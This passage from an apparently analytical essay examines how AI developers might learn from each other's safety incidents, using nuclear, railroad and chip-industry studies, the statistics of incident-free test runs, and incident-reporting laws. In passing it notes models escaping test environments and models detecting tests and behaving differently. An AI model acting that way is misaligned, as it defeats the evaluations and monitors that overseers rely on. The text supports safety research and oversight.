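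| Wartime ships | Unlikely, since the government was the customer | Likely. The government could pass methods between yards | Possible |
| Rockets | Possible. A launcher must reassure customers after a failure | Likely where an outside inquiry can demand changes | Possible, if launchers buy the same parts |
| Railroads | Possible, if shippers avoid accident-prone lines | Yes. Dahlin and Baum found that it carried some of the learning | Possible |
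| Nuclear plants | Unlikely, since most utilities were local monopolies | Yes, and it may explain most of the fall | Likely. Four companies had built all 47 reactors |

In nuclear power, stricter regulation and information sharing both began soon after the Three Mile Island accident and reached every plant. Rust and Rothwell (1995), in *Optimal Response to Shift in Regulatory Regime*, use the accident as a natural experiment in regulation, treating it as a sudden and permanent increase in the NRC's strictness. Because both changes came together, comparing plants before and after the accident can't isolate the effect of INPO's reports.

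In more recent work on semiconductors, Goldberg and Juhász find substantial learning across borders and think that firms' shared customers and suppliers help spread knowledge. They add that much of this sharing is deliberate and that firms can stop it.

### What carries over to AI

The railroad results are probably the most useful for AI, because outside evaluators and contractors already work with several developers. In 2026, Irregular's warnings reached some of those developers before Anthropic's public account did. If AI resembles the railroads, having a good investigator report to everyone may do more for safety than leaving each company to study its rivals.

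It is less certain that lessons will last as models change. Irwin and Klenow found that experience with one generation of memory chips helped with the next in only two of seven cases. Gruber (1998), in *Learning by Doing and Spillovers*, found that such help was widespread for another kind of memory chip. *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* reports that firms also lose some knowledge when they move a new process away from where they developed it. For AI, a rule such as "check that the test cannot reach the internet" should outlast many models, while a filter tuned to one model's answers may be of little use for the next.

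Failures at AI companies are also harder to see than failed space launches, which University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) describes as "high profile and hard to conceal". Anthropic's earliest incident of 2026 went unnoticed for about three months. A company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them, so its record may get worse as its conduct improves. If its true number of incidents falls from 10 to 6 while the share it notices rises from 30% to 80%, the recorded number rises from 3 to almost 5.

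### How many clean runs would show an improvement?

Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. Suppose that the company now fixes the fault and has no further incidents. If each run has the same small chance r of an incident, the chance of none in n runs is:

(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn)

If the incident rate is r, the chance of seeing no incidents in n runs falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The 95% upper bound on the rate after n runs without an incident is therefore about 3/n. This bound falls to the earlier rate of 3 in 141,006 only after roughly 141,000 further runs without an incident. After 20,000, the true rate could still be as high as one in 6,700, about seven times the earlier rate.

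Even 141,000 clean runs would not prove an improvement, because the earlier rate is uncertain too. If the fix had done nothing, each of the three incidents would have been equally likely to fall in the first 141,000 runs or the second. The chance of all three falling in the first would be (1/2)³, or 12.5%. About 242,000 clean runs would be needed to bring that chance below 5%.

The calculation also assumes that the runs are independent. A developer may run one test hundreds of times in the same environment, so a single wrong setting can affect every run, and a harmless setting can make every run look safe. Anthropic's three incidents themselves involved six runs. If runs come in groups of m, and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the runs are worth only this many independent ones:

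effective runs = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If the runs come in groups of 100 with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 141,000 runs give about as much information as 13,000 independent ones. The upper bound is then one in 4,300, about 11 times the earlier rate.

New models weaken the evidence further. A developer that does 20,000 runs a month needs about seven months to reach 141,000. If it releases a new model every three months, no model will have more than 60,000 runs, and the bound for each will be more than twice the earlier rate. Combining runs from different models makes sense only if the models behave alike. A more capable model might find a way out of the test that the previous one missed, or might be better at recognising a real target and stopping.

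A developer can get evidence faster by causing the problem on purpose. It could leave a harmless, monitored gap in 200 tests and count how often the monitor stops the model from going through it. If the monitor succeeds in all 200, the upper bound on its failure rate is about 1.5%. The tests show whether the monitor works against a known fault, but not how many unknown faults there are.

### Known methods that companies do not use

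A company may know how to prevent a failure and still not prevent it. In the *2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) write that many recent AI incidents "have been preventable with existing methods". They want stronger incentives and accountability, because better methods won't help if developers don't adopt them. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The report began with a meeting in May, before any of that year's testing incidents became public.

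Their clearest example is sexual images made without consent. They consider the science of preventing such images comparatively mature, but say that a lack of common standards, slow adoption, and safeguards that are too easy to remove hold prevention back. Some commercial providers had no effective safeguards against "nudification", the use of AI to undress people in pictures.

Other problems still need new methods. A developer that releases a model's weights cannot yet reliably stop people from retraining it for harm, and some models detect when they are being tested and behave differently. Bengio and colleagues say "many" incidents were preventable but give no number in their summary. Hindsight can also inflate the count of preventable incidents. After an accident, people can easily name the precaution that would have stopped it, but the company had to choose among hundreds of precautions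 beforehand.

A method can go unused for ordinary reasons. The company pays for it while other people get much of the benefit, or the engineers who know about it cannot delay a release. Often nothing has gone wrong yet, as with the foam on Atlantis. A company can also wrongly believe that a method is already in place. In 2026, several developers thought their contractor had taken the old precaution of isolating a test from the internet.

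In 1986–1991, after years of inspections and shared reports, the riskiest nuclear plant in the sample still had more than eight times the shutdown risk of the safest. Reactors on the same site under the same management usually performed alike. David and colleagues see this as a sign that the quality of management matters, though most of these reactors also had the same design and age.

How much a safeguard helps depends on how well it works and how widely a company uses it. If all tests are equally risky, a safeguard that covers 30% of tests and stops 80% of the incidents in them prevents 24% of all incidents. Improving it to stop 95% raises the figure to about 29%, while extending the original to 90% of tests raises it to 72%. A study that counted new methods passing between companies would miss the larger gain here, which comes from using an existing method more widely.

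### What incident reports could add

California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act require large developers to report serious incidents to the authorities. These reports could give researchers more reliable dates and reveal incidents that companies never announced. If the reports stated when each incident happened, when the company found it and when it fixed it, researchers could compare how quickly companies found and fixed incidents before and after a rival's disclosure.

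If developers reported the causes of their incidents, a researcher could test for learning more directly by counting how many incidents repeat a cause that another developer reported at least three months earlier. If 12 of 20 incidents were repeats in one year and 4 of 20 in the next, with similar amounts of testing, companies would seem to be learning from each other. A regulator's warning could cause the same fall, so the researcher would also need to know what regulators had told each company.

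Counts alone would be of limited use. If reports rise from 4 to 10 while test runs rise from 100,000 to 500,000, the number of reports per run has halved. David and colleagues could calculate risk because the NRC regularly published records of when each reactor was running. Laws that require companies to report only serious incidents don't produce a record of uneventful operation, and they leave out most near misses.

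To fill the gap, a developer could state in each report the model, the number of similar runs, the share of testing that staff had monitored, and whether a known precaution would have prevented the incident. Bengio and colleagues list shared incident reporting among the needs common to every risk area they cover. Authorities would have to use the same definitions, or one event might count as an incident in California but not in Europe. They would also need to let researchers see the details, because a yearly total without company names could not show who learned from whom.
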